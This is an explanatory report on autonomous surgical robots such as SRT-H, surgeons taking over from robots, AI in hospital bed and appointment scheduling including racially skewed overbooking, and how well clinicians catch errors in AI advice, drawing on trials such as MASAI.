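The best-known attempt to go beyond fixed plans is SRT-H, a system from Johns Hopkins and Stanford (Kim, Chen and colleagues, Science Robotics, July 2025). It controls a da Vinci robot, and its task was part of a gallbladder removal. The robot has to find the duct and the artery that connect the gallbladder to the body, close each with clips, and cut between the clips.

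SRT-H consists of two AI models. One plans in words and the other moves the arms. *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips* explains how they work together:

1. Every three seconds, the planner looks at the five latest images from the camera inside the body.
2. It names the next step, such as "place second clip on left tube". It also decides whether something has gone wrong and, if so, writes a correction, such as "move right arm to the right".
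3. The second model receives only one of these instructions: the correction if the planner has detected a problem, and otherwise the next step.
4. The second model combines that instruction with the images from the main camera and two more on the robot's wrists, and produces about two seconds of movement.

In one of the team's videos, the clip applier reaches for both tubes instead of one. The planner detects the error and issues a correction, and the arm moves until only one tube is between its jaws. To teach the robot to recover from such errors, the researchers put it in bad positions, such as a missed grasp, and recorded a person recovering from them. The team's project page, *SRT-H* (2025), explains that recovery matters because the chance of failure grows with the length of the procedure. A robot that got each step right 99% of the time but could not recover from errors would complete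 all 17 steps of this task only 84% of the time.

Kim and colleagues tested SRT-H on eight pig gallbladders it had not seen before, and it succeeded on all eight. It corrected itself about six times per procedure, according to ZME Science. Nobody intervened in its movements, but it paused for people to load clips and change tools, which a surgical nurse would normally do. In a preliminary comparison, it moved more smoothly than an expert surgeon but took nearly 41% longer.

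The result is impressive, but eight procedures are too few to establish a low failure rate. A robot that failed one time in five would still complete eight in a row about 17% of the time. The planner also made mistakes despite the perfect score. It was right about whether a correction was necessary 95% of the time, and chose the right kind of correction 70% of the time. At 20 decisions a minute, a 5% error rate means about one wrong decision a minute. Most of these errors must have been harmless, or the robot must have recovered from them in time.

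Other surgical tasks have proved harder. In *Trajectory Divergence Horizon Decision for Reliable Dual-Arm Surgical Subtask Manipulation* (2026), the best of several learned systems picked up a surgical needle in 18 of 20 trials but regrasped it correctly in only 12, an overall success rate of 60%.

The SRT-H study used gallbladders removed from dead pigs, so the tissue did not bleed or move with breathing, and no other organs got in the way. The robot still performed well when the team used red dye to imitate the look of blood, but dye does not flow from a cut artery and hide it. SRT-H also did not clear away the tissue that hides the two tubes, which a surgeon must do before clipping and cutting them, or detach the gallbladder from the liver afterwards.

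### Tests in live animals

STAR, an older robot from the same laboratory, performed keyhole surgery on four live pigs in 2022, according to Cosmos' *Watch robot perform gallbladder surgery in pig*. Unlike SRT-H, it needed specially marked tissue and a rigid plan.

*From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (Yee, Oh and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest later test of a learned system. The team, which includes staff of the robotics company Rosota, trained a two-armed robot on 849 recordings of surgery on four live rabbits. The robot then attempted to remove the appendix from four others, cutting with a high-frequency electric current. It succeeded in three, working for 15 to 34 seconds without the surgeon touching the instruments. In the fourth, a safety limit on the arm's joints stopped the robot before it reached any tissue, and the surgeon finished by hand. All four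 rabbits survived the week of follow-up.

The rabbit robot was less autonomous than SRT-H. The surgeon pressed a key to move it from one phase to the next, such as from lifting the appendix to cutting it. Yee and colleagues had built software to recognize the phase from camera images, but in the live animals its labels matched the surgeon's only 24.6% of the time. They attribute this to a change of camera, which made the images look different from those used in training. SRT-H's planner depends on recognizing the current step in much the same way, so its accuracy on dead tissue is weak evidence of how it would perform in a living body.

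Learned systems have also controlled the surgical camera. In *An Expertise Transfer Framework For Autonomous Surgical Assistance*, a robot controlled the view during kidney removals in live pigs while a surgeon operated. A camera error could leave the surgeon with a poor view, but it would not cut tissue.

*Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery*, a review of AI in chest cancer surgery, found no clinical investigations of autonomous surgical AI in human patients. Bone-milling robots do operate on people, but they follow a plan that a surgeon has approved.

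### Humanoid robots under remote control

The human-shaped robots that made news in July 2026 by removing gallbladders from live pigs were not autonomous. *In vivo feasibility study of humanoid robots in surgery* (Liang, Thareja and colleagues, 2026) describes two operations in which a senior surgeon at a console controlled the robot's instruments. Software calculated the arm movements needed to follow the surgeon's hands but made no surgical decisions. This is Level 0 on Yang and colleagues' scale, so the robots rank below a bone mill despite their human shape.

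A human assistant did most of the work at the bedside, though a second humanoid briefly held the camera and pulled back tissue during the first operation. No clip applier fitted the robot, so the team clipped the duct and artery by ordinary keyhole surgery, a step that SRT-H had done by itself on dead tissue. The second operation took 32 minutes at the console, including 23 minutes to free the gallbladder from the liver, a step that SRT-H did not attempt.

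Under remote control, the robot's instruments followed the surgeon's hands with a delay of about 156 milliseconds, slightly longer than the 150 that earlier researchers considered desirable. The team had to position or recalibrate the robot eight times in the first operation and four in the second, partly because the pig's breathing shifted the ports where the instruments entered. The surgeons and trainees rated the robot's overall readiness for clinical use at 2.5 out of 5.

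In *Humanoid Robots as First Assistants in Endoscopic Surgery*, Cho, Mangulabnan and colleagues (2026) tested a humanoid as a surgeon's assistant, also by remote control. They write that the operator met the cognitive demands "for now". Both studies provide evidence about whether a humanoid can hold and move surgical instruments, but not about whether one could operate without a surgeon.

### Taking over from a moving robot

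Axel Krieger, who led the SRT-H work, told Science Friday that a surgeon would supervise the robot and could always stop it and take over. Nobody needed to intervene in the eight procedures, so the study did not test whether a surgeon could do so in time.

If an instrument moves in the wrong direction at 5 mm per second and the surgeon takes 1.5 seconds to notice and press stop, the instrument travels 5 × 1.5 = 7.5 mm, about the width of an adult's main bile duct. The reaction time is an assumption, and a surgeon who is tired or looking at another screen might take longer. Instruments can also move much faster. Yee and colleagues capped their robot's speed at 50 mm per second, at which an instrument would travel 75 mm during the same delay. Keeping the distance below 1 mm would mean limiting the speed to about 0.67 mm per second, which is too slow for most surgery.

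The surgeon also has to decide whether a movement is really a mistake. A robot that corrects itself six times per procedure makes six visible errors that it can fix without help. A surgeon who takes over every time gains little from the robot, but waiting is risky. SRT-H's planner checks the scene every three seconds, and an instrument moving at 5 mm per second can travel 15 mm in that time. Waiting may be fine while a clip applier is still open, but not when scissors are closing on the wrong tube.

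Automatic limits can react faster than a person. The rabbit robot could switch on its cutting current only if five conditions held, including that the instrument's jaws were closed and that the operator had enabled the current. It would also stop if an instrument moved more than 5 mm from its pivot point at the entry port, where sideways force can injure the abdominal wall. The deviation never exceeded 0.84 mm while the robot was controlling itself, and every reading above 5 mm that day came while a person was controlling the arms remotely. Limits like these guard against clumsy movements, but they cannot detect whether the robot is about to cut the right structure.

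An emergency stop should not depend on the software that is making the mistake. In *Language-Conditioned Behavioral Cloning for Autonomous Endoscope Guidance* (2026), a camera robot stopped on the spoken command "stop" in all ten trials, although it leveled the picture in only five. The command went through speech recognition and then to the same AI model that moved the camera, so a fault in that model could also disable the stop command. Ten successes are also too few to rely on, because a command that failed once in 20 uses would still work in all ten trials about 60% of the time. A physical switch that cuts the arm's power or applies its brakes bypasses the AI model.

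Even when a robot stops reliably, the patient can still be in danger. If it stops while gripping an artery, it keeps its grip while the patient's body moves with each breath. Someone has to decide whether to hold the instruments still, open their jaws or withdraw them, and the right choice depends on what the instruments are holding. Liang and colleagues held the instruments in a stable position during pauses and checked that the system worked before resuming.

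The handover can also go wrong. The one rabbit operation that failed did so at this point, because the surgeon had passed over control while one arm was in an awkward position. Before each handover, the surgeon compared six measurements of the instruments' position with the range in the training recordings. In one of the three successful operations, all six were within range. In the other two, only four were, so the robot's makers had less reason to expect it to succeed.

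Surgeons already take over from one another during training. In *Adjacent-room dual-console Remote Surgical Training (ReST) with takeover capability*, Spirito, Sciorio and colleagues (2026) tested this on pigs with two da Vinci consoles in adjacent rooms. Taking over from a robot may be harder than taking over from a trainee, who can explain what they were trying to do. SRT-H's written instructions may help, because the surgeon can read which step the robot is attempting. The surgeon must also be able to finish the operation by hand, but Yang and colleagues warn that basic surgical skills may decline as robots do more of the work.

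### Standards for surgical robots

Two documents from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) deal with these machines. One of them, IEC TR 60601-4-1, is a technical report, so it offers guidance but sets no requirements. *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* explains that the report describes a machine's autonomy through four functions instead of a single level: generating options, selecting one, executing it and monitoring the result. The table applies these functions to three of the robots above.

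| Function | da Vinci | TSolution One | SRT-H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generate options | Surgeon | Software | Software |
| Select one | Surgeon | Surgeon | Software |
| Execute it | Surgeon, through the robot | Robot | Robot |
| Monitor the result | Surgeon | Surgeon | Software, with a surgeon able to stop it |

This is more informative than a level because it shows which job the surgeon has given up. The surgeon using TSolution One still chooses the plan, whereas SRT-H makes that choice itself every three seconds. A surgeon could not approve each choice without greatly slowing the operation. Lee and colleagues object that the report covers only technical measures and leaves out how surgeon and robot work together. Such measures can miss takeover time, for example, which depends on the surgeon as well as the machine.

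IEC 80601-2-77, a full standard, sets requirements for the basic safety and "essential performance" of robotically assisted surgical equipment. Essential performance means the clinical functions whose failure would put the patient at unacceptable risk. For a robot like da Vinci, these would include following the surgeon's hands accurately, which engineers can measure on a bench. For a robot like SRT-H, they would also have to include choosing the right tube to cut, which requires testing on many patients' anatomies, including unusual ones.

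## What do AI systems decide in hospital logistics?

Hospitals use AI to help decide which bed a patient gets, when an operation starts, how many nurses work a shift and where to keep spare infusion pumps. At most hospitals that have described their systems, the software makes a forecast or recommendation and a staff member decides. AI systems act by themselves mainly when they book appointments or carry supplies. A bad decision about beds can keep a very sick patient in an emergency department for hours, although Xu and colleagues put hospital automation in R0, their lowest risk tier.

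### Forecasts and objectives

Most of these systems forecast demand, search for the plan that scores best against an objective, and then either carry it out or recommend it to someone.

Discharges are often forecast because they determine when beds come free. *A systematic literature review of predicting patient discharges* (Pahlevani, Taghavi and Vanberkel, 2024) covers 101 papers that predict when patients leave, how many leave and where they go. *Toward Real-Time Discharge Volume Predictions in Multisite Health Care Systems* (Acosta-Perez, Boutilier and colleagues, 2025) uses 174,799 discharge records from a 505-bed and a 56-bed hospital in the American Midwest. Its models are based on the time of day, recent transfers, open discharge orders and how long patients had been in bed. At the larger hospital, about 21 patients left in a typical four-hour period, and the best forecast was off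 by about three on average.

*Developing and Evaluating an Automated Bed Assignment Algorithm in a Tertiary Hospital* (Oh, Ng and Zeng, 2023) describes a bed assignment program at Changi General Hospital in Singapore. Each bed must suit the patient's sex, infection status, medical specialty and chosen price class. The program first finds beds for patients at the two highest of five urgency levels, then for anyone who has waited at least 16 hours, then for everyone else. Within each group, it scores every possible pairing of patient and bed and proposes the set of pairings with the highest total score. It follows fixed rules and does not learn from data.

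Rules like these contain clinical judgments. At Changi, a level 5 patient who has waited 16 hours gets a bed before a level 3 patient who has waited 15. That may well be fair, but somebody had to decide it, and the program applies that decision to every admission.

An objective can also leave out the patient's interests. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) includes a simplified hospital for testing AI agents. To transfer a patient, an agent must find a free bed on the right ward, with isolation if the patient needs it, and the old bed then needs cleaning. Each transfer, discharge or cleaning adds 1 to the plan's cost, so moving a frail patient counts the same as cleaning an empty bed. The only listed requirement for a discharge is that the patient is in the bed. A real hospital would also need a clinician to decide that the patient is fit to leave.

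AI systems that schedule operating rooms predict how long each operation will take and usually balance idle time against overtime. Suppose a hospital books four two-hour operations into an eight-hour day and each takes 15 minutes longer than predicted. The last one starts 45 minutes late and ends an hour after the staff's shift. If the hospital does not allow overtime, it has to cancel that patient's operation. Staffing also depends on a forecast. If a hospital plans one nurse for every six patients and expects 24 patients on a ward, it will roster four nurses. If there are 30 patients, each nurse has seven or eight.

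In the future, agents may link several of these decisions. The Hospitalist's *Multiagent AI Systems in Health Care* (2025) describes a hypothetical patient with a suspected blocked bowel. One agent would time the CT scan and another would alert the staff who take the patient there. Others would alert the surgeons, reserve a bed and tell operating room staff what equipment to prepare. This is a proposal, and the article reports no hospital that works this way.

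### Systems that recommend and systems that act

At Changi, the bed program produces several recommendations in under ten seconds, whereas staff needed three to five minutes to place one patient. Staff review the recommendations before assigning beds. The hospital tested the program on 64 scenarios and revised it over nine meetings until its choices resembled the staff's. In a later survey of ten users, half thought it saved between 30 minutes and two hours per shift. This is decent evidence that the program follows the hospital's rules, but it doesn't show that patients got beds sooner or had better outcomes.

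Another Singapore hospital, Tan Tock Seng, has a similar system that applies more than 300 rules to recommend a bed. According to GovInsider's *Tan Tock Seng Hospital builds “artificial brain” to manage services*, two staff per shift now manage 1,700 beds, a job that used to take at least four.

Other hospitals use only the forecast. Becker's Hospital Review's *Predictive flow helps University Health cut length of stay* describes a hospital system in San Antonio, Texas, where staff discuss predicted arrivals, discharges and free beds at daily meetings. Within nine months, the average stay fell by more than half a day and waits for a bed in the emergency department halved. These figures come from a webinar about the hospital's partnership with the software's vendor, LeanTaaS. The hospital also changed how its teams worked together, so it is unclear how much the software contributed. GE HealthCare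 sells a similar product that forecasts capacity 72 hours ahead. Pennic (2026), in *GE HealthCare Launches CareIntellect for Operations*, names Duke Health as a customer.

At Queen Elizabeth Hospital in Hong Kong, a dashboard replaced the phone calls staff made to match patients with beds. The South China Morning Post reported that the share of patients who left before 1 p.m. rose from about 40% to 55%.

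Evidence about systems that act alone is weaker. AuntMinnieEurope's *RCR* reports that several Finnish counties use BeeHealthy, a platform that handles scheduling, identification and consent "without a human at any step". The example came from the chief medical officer of Amazon Web Services, which sells cloud computing to health systems, and the article gives no error rate.

In February 2026 Kontakt.io announced an agent that decides where medical equipment should go and schedules the work of moving it. The press release, *Kontakt.io Introduces Supply Chain AI to Transform Care Support Operations* (2026), mentions pilots at "leading U.S. hospitals" but names none and does not explain whether staff approve the tasks. The company's *Kontakt.io Launches Patient Flow AI to Set a New Standard* (2026) is just as vague about a discharge agent, which supposedly both informs caregivers' decisions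 and "automates action".

Delivery robots typically steer themselves between fixed stops, while staff load and unload them. Tan Tock Seng Hospital was using some on a test ward by July 2023, according to NHG Health's *Tan Tock Seng Hospital’s Rapid Testing Smart Ward Previews the Future State* (2023). A late delivery of linen causes little harm, but a late urgent antibiotic could delay treatment. Some automatic actions need no AI. For example, when staff at Tan Tock Seng deactivate a departing patient's electronic tag, the system alerts the bed managers, starts the bill and calls housekeeping.

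| System | What the software does | Who takes the final step | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changi bed assignment | Proposes a bed for each waiting patient | Bed management staff | Test scenarios and a staff survey, Oh and colleagues |
| Tan Tock Seng bed assignment | Recommends a bed using over 300 rules | Two staff per shift | Interview with the hospital's chief operating officer, GovInsider |
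| San Antonio patient flow | Forecasts arrivals, discharges and free beds | Staff at daily meetings | Before-and-after figures, Becker's Hospital Review |
| BeeHealthy in Finland | Handles scheduling, identification and consent | Software | An Amazon executive's account, AuntMinnieEurope |
| Kontakt.io equipment agent | Decides where equipment goes and schedules the work | Unclear | Press release |

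### Thirty discharges that are each 90% likely

Logistics may be a less safe place to start with autonomous AI than many people assume. ICT&health's *Healthcare needs AI agents but fears losing control* (2026) lists scheduling among the tasks with relatively low clinical risk. *From Single Chatbots to Governed Agent Ecosystems* (2026), a design for hospital agents, rates bed assignment as medium risk, or high if a service deadline is missed, but never as safety-critical.

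Suppose a bed agent finds 30 patients who are each 90% likely to go home by the afternoon, and it assigns all 30 beds to new patients. On average, only 30 × 0.9 = 27 patients leave, so three new patients have to wait in the emergency department. If the departures are independent, the chance that all 30 patients leave is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%, and six or more beds will still be occupied on about 7% of days.

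All 30 forecasts may be correct, but the agent mistakenly treats "90% likely" as "certain" when it adds them up. A clinician who reviewed the forecasts one at a time could agree with all of them and miss this mistake, so the hospital would do better to have someone check the total.

If the agent promised only 25 beds, it would be short on about 7% of days, but on an average day two beds would stand empty while people wait. Staff already face this trade-off. Acosta-Perez and colleagues explain that hospitals often hold beds for patients coming from surgery or intensive care, which makes emergency department patients wait longer. Better forecasts would let hospitals hold fewer beds.

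Departures are not really independent, because a slow pharmacy or a shortage of ambulances can delay many patients at once. Acosta-Perez and colleagues forecast afternoon discharges four hours ahead, with an average error of 16% at the larger hospital and 35% at the smaller one. For 30 discharges, a 16% error is about five beds too many or too few.

These waits may lead to deaths. *Association between delays to patient admission from the emergency department* (2022) covers 5.2 million people admitted through major English emergency departments. After adjusting for factors including age, other illnesses and crowding, it reports one extra death for every 82 patients who moved to a bed later than six to eight hours after arrival. If the agent's error delayed three patients a day past that point, or 1,095 a year, the same ratio would mean about 13 extra deaths a year.

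The error can also worsen the next day's bed shortage. Howlett, Cameron and Wood (2026) found that each hour a medical patient waited for a bed was associated with 2.15 extra hours on the ward afterwards. At that rate, three patients who each wait six hours would use about 39 more hours of bed time. Howlett and colleagues also estimate one extra death for every 69 medical patients who wait more than four hours for a bed.

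Nobody has proved that waiting causes these deaths. *Emergency Department Boarding and Mortality* (Altamura, Nurchis and colleagues, 2026) pooled 20 studies and concluded that the combined death rates do not establish cause and effect. Patients who were admitted early or did not wait had a pooled death rate of 10.2%, compared with 4.8% in the four-hour group. This is probably because hospitals tend to admit the sickest patients first, so it is not evidence that waiting is safe. The English study adjusted for many such differences between patients but could not remove them all. Long waits probably cause some deaths, but the figure of 13 is only a rough guide.

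### Overbooking and longer waits for Black patients

Clinics lose time when patients miss appointments, so some of them book two people into one slot. A common method, predictive overbooking, estimates each patient's chance of attending and then looks for the schedule that minimizes a combined measure of patients' waiting time and the clinician's idle time and overtime. Two patients who share a slot will both turn up 81% of the time if each is 90% likely to attend, but only 36% of the time if each is 60% likely. The schedule that minimizes this measure therefore pairs the patients who are most likely to miss their appointments.

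*Ethical Redress of Racial Inequities in AI* (Shanklin, Samorani and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with five patients and four half-hour slots. Two patients with a low predicted chance of attending share a slot, and a third has the next one. If the first two both come, one of them waits 30 minutes and the third starts late too. The patients with a high predicted chance of attending rarely or never wait.

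In the United States, Black patients miss more appointments on average, partly because more of them have low incomes and difficulty with transport. *Overbooked and Overlooked* (Samorani, Harris and colleagues, 2021) showed mathematically how this leads to longer waits, and tested scheduling methods on simulated data and data from a large specialty clinic. *Study: Scheduling systems lead to longer wait times for Black patients* (Jercich) reports that the clinic's data covered about 40,000 appointments. With the standard method, Black patients waited about 30% longer than others. The software did not need data on race to produce this gap. A Black patient who arrived on time could wait longer because the software had predicted a no-show.

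The team's preferred correction keeps the predictions unchanged but has the software minimize the waiting time of the racial group it expects to wait longest, instead of everyone's waiting time. Shanklin and colleagues compare this with three alternatives. In the table, a higher combined cost of waiting, idle time and overtime means lower schedule quality.

| Method | Extra wait for Black patients | Loss of schedule quality |
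|---|---|---|
| Standard predictive overbooking | About 30% | Baseline |
| No individual predictions | None | 14% |
| Predictions without socioeconomic data | 10% | 4% |
| Minimize the wait of the individuals expected to wait longest | 8% | 4% |
| Minimize the wait of the racial group expected to wait longest | Not significant | 1% |

Removing socioeconomic data, such as zip codes and employment status, only partly solves the problem, because a patient's record of missed appointments still correlates with race. Using race directly works best in these figures, though some clinics may be reluctant. Shanklin and colleagues thought US rules were unlikely to forbid it in scheduling, but noted that the law varies by use and country.

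Three of the 2022 paper's four authors worked on the original, and the paper reuses the same results, so it is not a replication. No one appears to have independently tested the finding on another clinic's data. The size of the gap would probably vary with how much attendance differs between groups and how heavily the clinic overbooks. The mechanism is hard to dispute because it follows from the objective.

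A clinic can also use the same kind of forecast to help patients attend. At MetroHealth in Cleveland, schedulers phoned a random selection of patients whose predicted risk of missing an appointment was at least 15% and offered help such as transport or a remote appointment. Black patients who were called had a 36% lower no-show rate than Black patients who were not called, according to Case Western Reserve University's *Case Western Reserve, MetroHealth researchers use AI to improve access to clinics* (2023). The calls take staff time, but they address the reasons patients miss appointments instead of making those patients wait longer.

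### Who supervises these systems

The people who supervise logistics software are mostly bed managers, schedulers and operations staff. They know the hospital well and can spot a patient sent to the wrong ward. They are less able to judge a forecast, and two people covering 1,700 beds cannot work through 300 rules for every admission. At Changi, all the surveyed staff ran the program before trying to assign beds themselves.

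AuntMinnieEurope quotes Hatim Abdulhussein, who leads an NHS innovation body in southeast England, as saying that "every agent should be paired with a human." This pairing would help with individual mistakes, such as assigning an infectious patient to a bed without isolation. It would do little about unfair overbooking, because each appointment looks reasonable by itself and the unfairness appears only when someone compares waiting times across thousands of patients.

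Hospitals could learn a lot from the recommendations that staff reject. If bed managers turn down 20 of every 100 proposed beds because confused patients need to be near the nurses, the hospital should add that requirement to the program. If they turn down none, the program may be excellent, or nobody may be checking its recommendations. A useful record would contain the recommendation, what the staff did instead, their reason and what happened to the patient.

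Hospitals seem to rarely publish figures on how often staff overrule such programs. Oh and colleagues emphasize staff satisfaction instead. *From Siloed Algorithms to Compliance-First Agentic Platforms* (2026) describes a prototype for hospital agents that keeps a permanent log of every request, including the user's role, the purpose, the legal jurisdiction and the agents involved. Those entries would help an investigator find out who started a task but would not show whether anyone disagreed with the result.

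### Administrative software and the law

In the United States, much of this software falls outside medical device law. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes software functions intended for "administrative support of a health care facility" from the definition of a medical device. Its examples include appointment schedules, admissions and inventory management. A vendor can sell a scheduling program without showing the FDA that it is safe or fair. The exclusion applies to each function separately, so the FDA might still regulate the part of a bed management program that predicts which patients are about to deteriorate.

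In the European Union and the United Kingdom, whether software counts as a medical device depends on whether its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing, monitoring or treating disease. Software that only allocates beds or appointments normally has no such purpose. EU guidance lists patient admission and appointment scheduling as typical functions of hospital information systems that are not medical devices. The legal test in all three places is based on the software's purpose, even though the harm in the bed example comes from how long people wait.

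The EU's AI Act, whose rules take effect in stages, covers some software that device law does not. It lists "emergency healthcare patient triage systems" as high-risk and sets requirements for them that include record-keeping and human oversight. There is good reason to include these systems. AuntMinnieEurope reports a researcher's example of a triage agent that recognizes a textbook description of a heart attack but may treat the same case as muscle pain when the patient uses different words.

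The Act's list does not mention bed assignment. A program that uses a physician's urgency score to find a suitable bed, as Changi's does, probably isn't a triage system. A program that calculates its own score and uses it to decide which emergency patient gets the last bed is much closer to one, even if its maker calls it a logistics tool. Staffing software can also be high-risk, under a separate entry on employment, if it assigns work based on a person's behavior or personal traits. A program that rosters nurses by their attendance records could therefore face stricter rules than one that decides how long a patient waits for a bed.

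## Do clinicians catch the errors of the AI they review?

Clinicians catch some of the AI's errors but miss many. When researchers planted mistakes in AI advice, experienced clinicians missed a large share of them, even after training on the weaknesses of AI. The main contrary evidence comes from MASAI, a breast-screening trial in which radiologists who worked with AI found more cancers than pairs of radiologists who worked without it. Reviewing AI output before acting on it can therefore work, but a hospital cannot assume that it does.

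### Wrong advice to trained physicians

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when one's own judgment or the evidence should overrule it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial of this bias in 44 physicians, which Qazi and colleagues ran in Pakistan in mid-2025. All the physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o and ordinary reference sources. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted clinically significant errors into the ChatGPT-4o recommendations for three of the cases.

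Physicians offered sound advice scored an average of 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those offered flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points. The leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the group offered sound advice and 76.1% in the other group. Only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, so these averages include people the errors could not have misled.

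The averages also appear to include the three cases in which both groups received sound advice. If the planted errors did no harm in those cases, the loss in the other three was about 28 points.

However, the comparison group received correct advice from the AI, which may explain part of the gap. A third group without any AI would have shown how much of the gap came from bad advice. The trial also doesn't show whether the course helped, because everyone took it, but it shows that physicians can still follow bad advice after completing such a course.

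### Mammograms and patient messages

Experience gives radiologists only some protection against AI errors. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, describes a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a rating supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten ratings were all correct, which built trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

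| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The effect may differ in size in a hospital. The study used no real AI, no patient depended on the ratings, and real products are wrong far less often than 12 times in 40. But a lower error rate would not necessarily make radiologists more careful, because they have little reason to doubt a tool that is almost always right.

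Software can also mislead a reader by marking nothing. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten NHS breast-screening readers interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI missed, their median sensitivity was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The study was small, and the researchers chose a set of cases in which the AI erred unusually often. In another experiment that Sánchez cites, wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about as much when they believed it came from a human expert as when they believed it came from an AI.

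PCMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal* describes a 2025 simulation in which Biro and colleagues tested review before action on a more routine job, answering patients' messages. Twenty primary care physicians from the Baltimore–Washington area received 18 messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors. The physicians could edit each draft before sending it.

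The physicians sent 35% to 45% of the erroneous drafts unedited, according to a summary by the medical reference service epocrates. Three-quarters of the physicians considered the drafts safe, and 13 to 15 of the 20 (65% to 75%) failed to deal with the errors adequately. Roughly three in ten must therefore have edited a draft and still left the error in it. A hospital that counted edits as proof of careful review would have been misled.

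Careful correction can also take more time than the AI draft saves. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes an analysis of 146,000 conversations between patients and primary care physicians at a large rural health system. The researchers conclude that physicians may take longer to edit an AI draft than to write the reply themselves. When that happens, a physician with a full inbox has a strong reason to send the draft unedited.

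### The errors that remain after review

Suppose an AI system is wrong in 2% of cases and reviewers catch 60% of its errors. In 10,000 cases, the AI makes 200 errors, reviewers correct 120, and the other 80 (0.8% of all cases) reach patients. If reviewers caught only 25% to 35% of errors, as in the message simulation, 130 to 150 would reach patients.

Reviewers also introduce new errors by overruling the AI when it is right. The table adds these to the errors that reviewers miss. Without any review, there would be 200 errors.

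| AI errors caught | Correct outputs wrongly overruled | AI errors left | New errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | None | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| 60% | 1% | 80 | 98 | 178 |
| 60% | 2% | 80 | 196 | 276 |
| 30% | 1% | 140 | 98 | 238 |

If reviewers catch 60% of errors, review adds more errors than it removes once they wrongly overrule more than about 1.2% of correct outputs (120 ÷ 9,800). This comparison is too simple because it counts all errors equally. The dermatologists who reviewed DERM's discharges overruled hundreds for lesions that turned out to be harmless, but an unnecessary clinic visit is much less serious than a missed melanoma, so a hospital might reasonably accept many extra visits to find one melanoma.

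The calculation gets less favorable to reviewers as AI improves. If the AI is wrong in only 0.2% of cases, reviewers who catch 60% of its errors correct 12 cases in 10,000. Wrongly overruling about one correct output in 800 would cancel out that benefit. The catch rate may also fall, since the remaining errors are probably the hardest to recognize.

There is some evidence that physicians reject good advice. In a trial by Goh and colleagues, which Sánchez also reviews, 50 physicians worked through complex written cases. The median score was 76% for those who could use GPT-4 and 74% for those with only conventional resources. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Goh and colleagues suggested that physicians had dismissed correct suggestions or written poor prompts, but tested neither explanation. GPT-4 is now an old model, so the gap between model and physician may well have grown.

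Medical Economics reports that in about 75% of studies on the subject, people overrode algorithms even after learning that the algorithm was more accurate, and that the effect was strongest among highly trained experts. Physicians trust AI too much in one study and too little in another. The same physician can make both mistakes, because it is hard to tell which outputs deserve trust.

### What happened in breast screening

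Between April 2021 and December 2022, the MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to mammogram screening with AI or to screening in which two radiologists read every mammogram without it. In the AI group, the AI gave each examination a score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. The radiologists also saw the AI's output to help them detect cancer.

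In earlier results, radiologists with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 in the comparison group, with 44% less reading work. Those figures could not rule out that the radiologists were missing other cancers. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results, which address this by counting interval cancers. These are cancers that screening does not find and that doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years of the last one.

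There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The team had set a limit of 20% more interval cancers with AI, and the top of the confidence interval falls just below it. The trial therefore shows that the AI approach was not meaningfully worse on this measure, but does not show that it was better. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

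Interval cancers did not become more common, even though most mammograms no longer had a second reader. This is reassuring about automation bias, because they should have increased if radiologists had largely stopped looking wherever the AI marked nothing, a concern the eye-tracking study might raise.

However, a radiologist still read every scan in MASAI, so it supports lighter review but not removing review altogether. It also tested only one AI system in one national program, and did not measure deaths from breast cancer or how many of the extra cancers would never have caused harm.

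Other programs have had similar results. PRAIM, a German study of 463,094 women, reported 6.7 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without, while the share of women called back stayed about the same, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. In the ScreenTrustCAD study, described in *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, AI plus one radiologist found at least as many cancers as two radiologists. AI alone had a detection rate 0.98 times that of the two radiologists (confidence interval 0.93 to 1.04). England is now testing the same change on a larger scale, in a trial expected to include nearly 700,000 women over three years. NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial* says a specialist will still see every scan.

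One reason radiologists did so much better here than in the experiments with planted errors is that the screening AI was rarely misleading, so its help outweighed its mistakes. Sánchez suggests another reason, that a radiologist can inspect a marked spot on a mammogram in seconds, whereas checking a written diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. No trial has tested this explanation directly, but if it is right, the success of AI in mammography is a poor guide to how well a physician can review a language model's treatment plan.

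One result for language models in real clinics is encouraging. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared the notes of physicians who had a chatbot's help with those of physicians who did not. A classification program could barely distinguish the two sets, which suggests that the physicians were not adopting the chatbot's assessments wholesale. The comparison does not show how many of the chatbot's errors they noticed.

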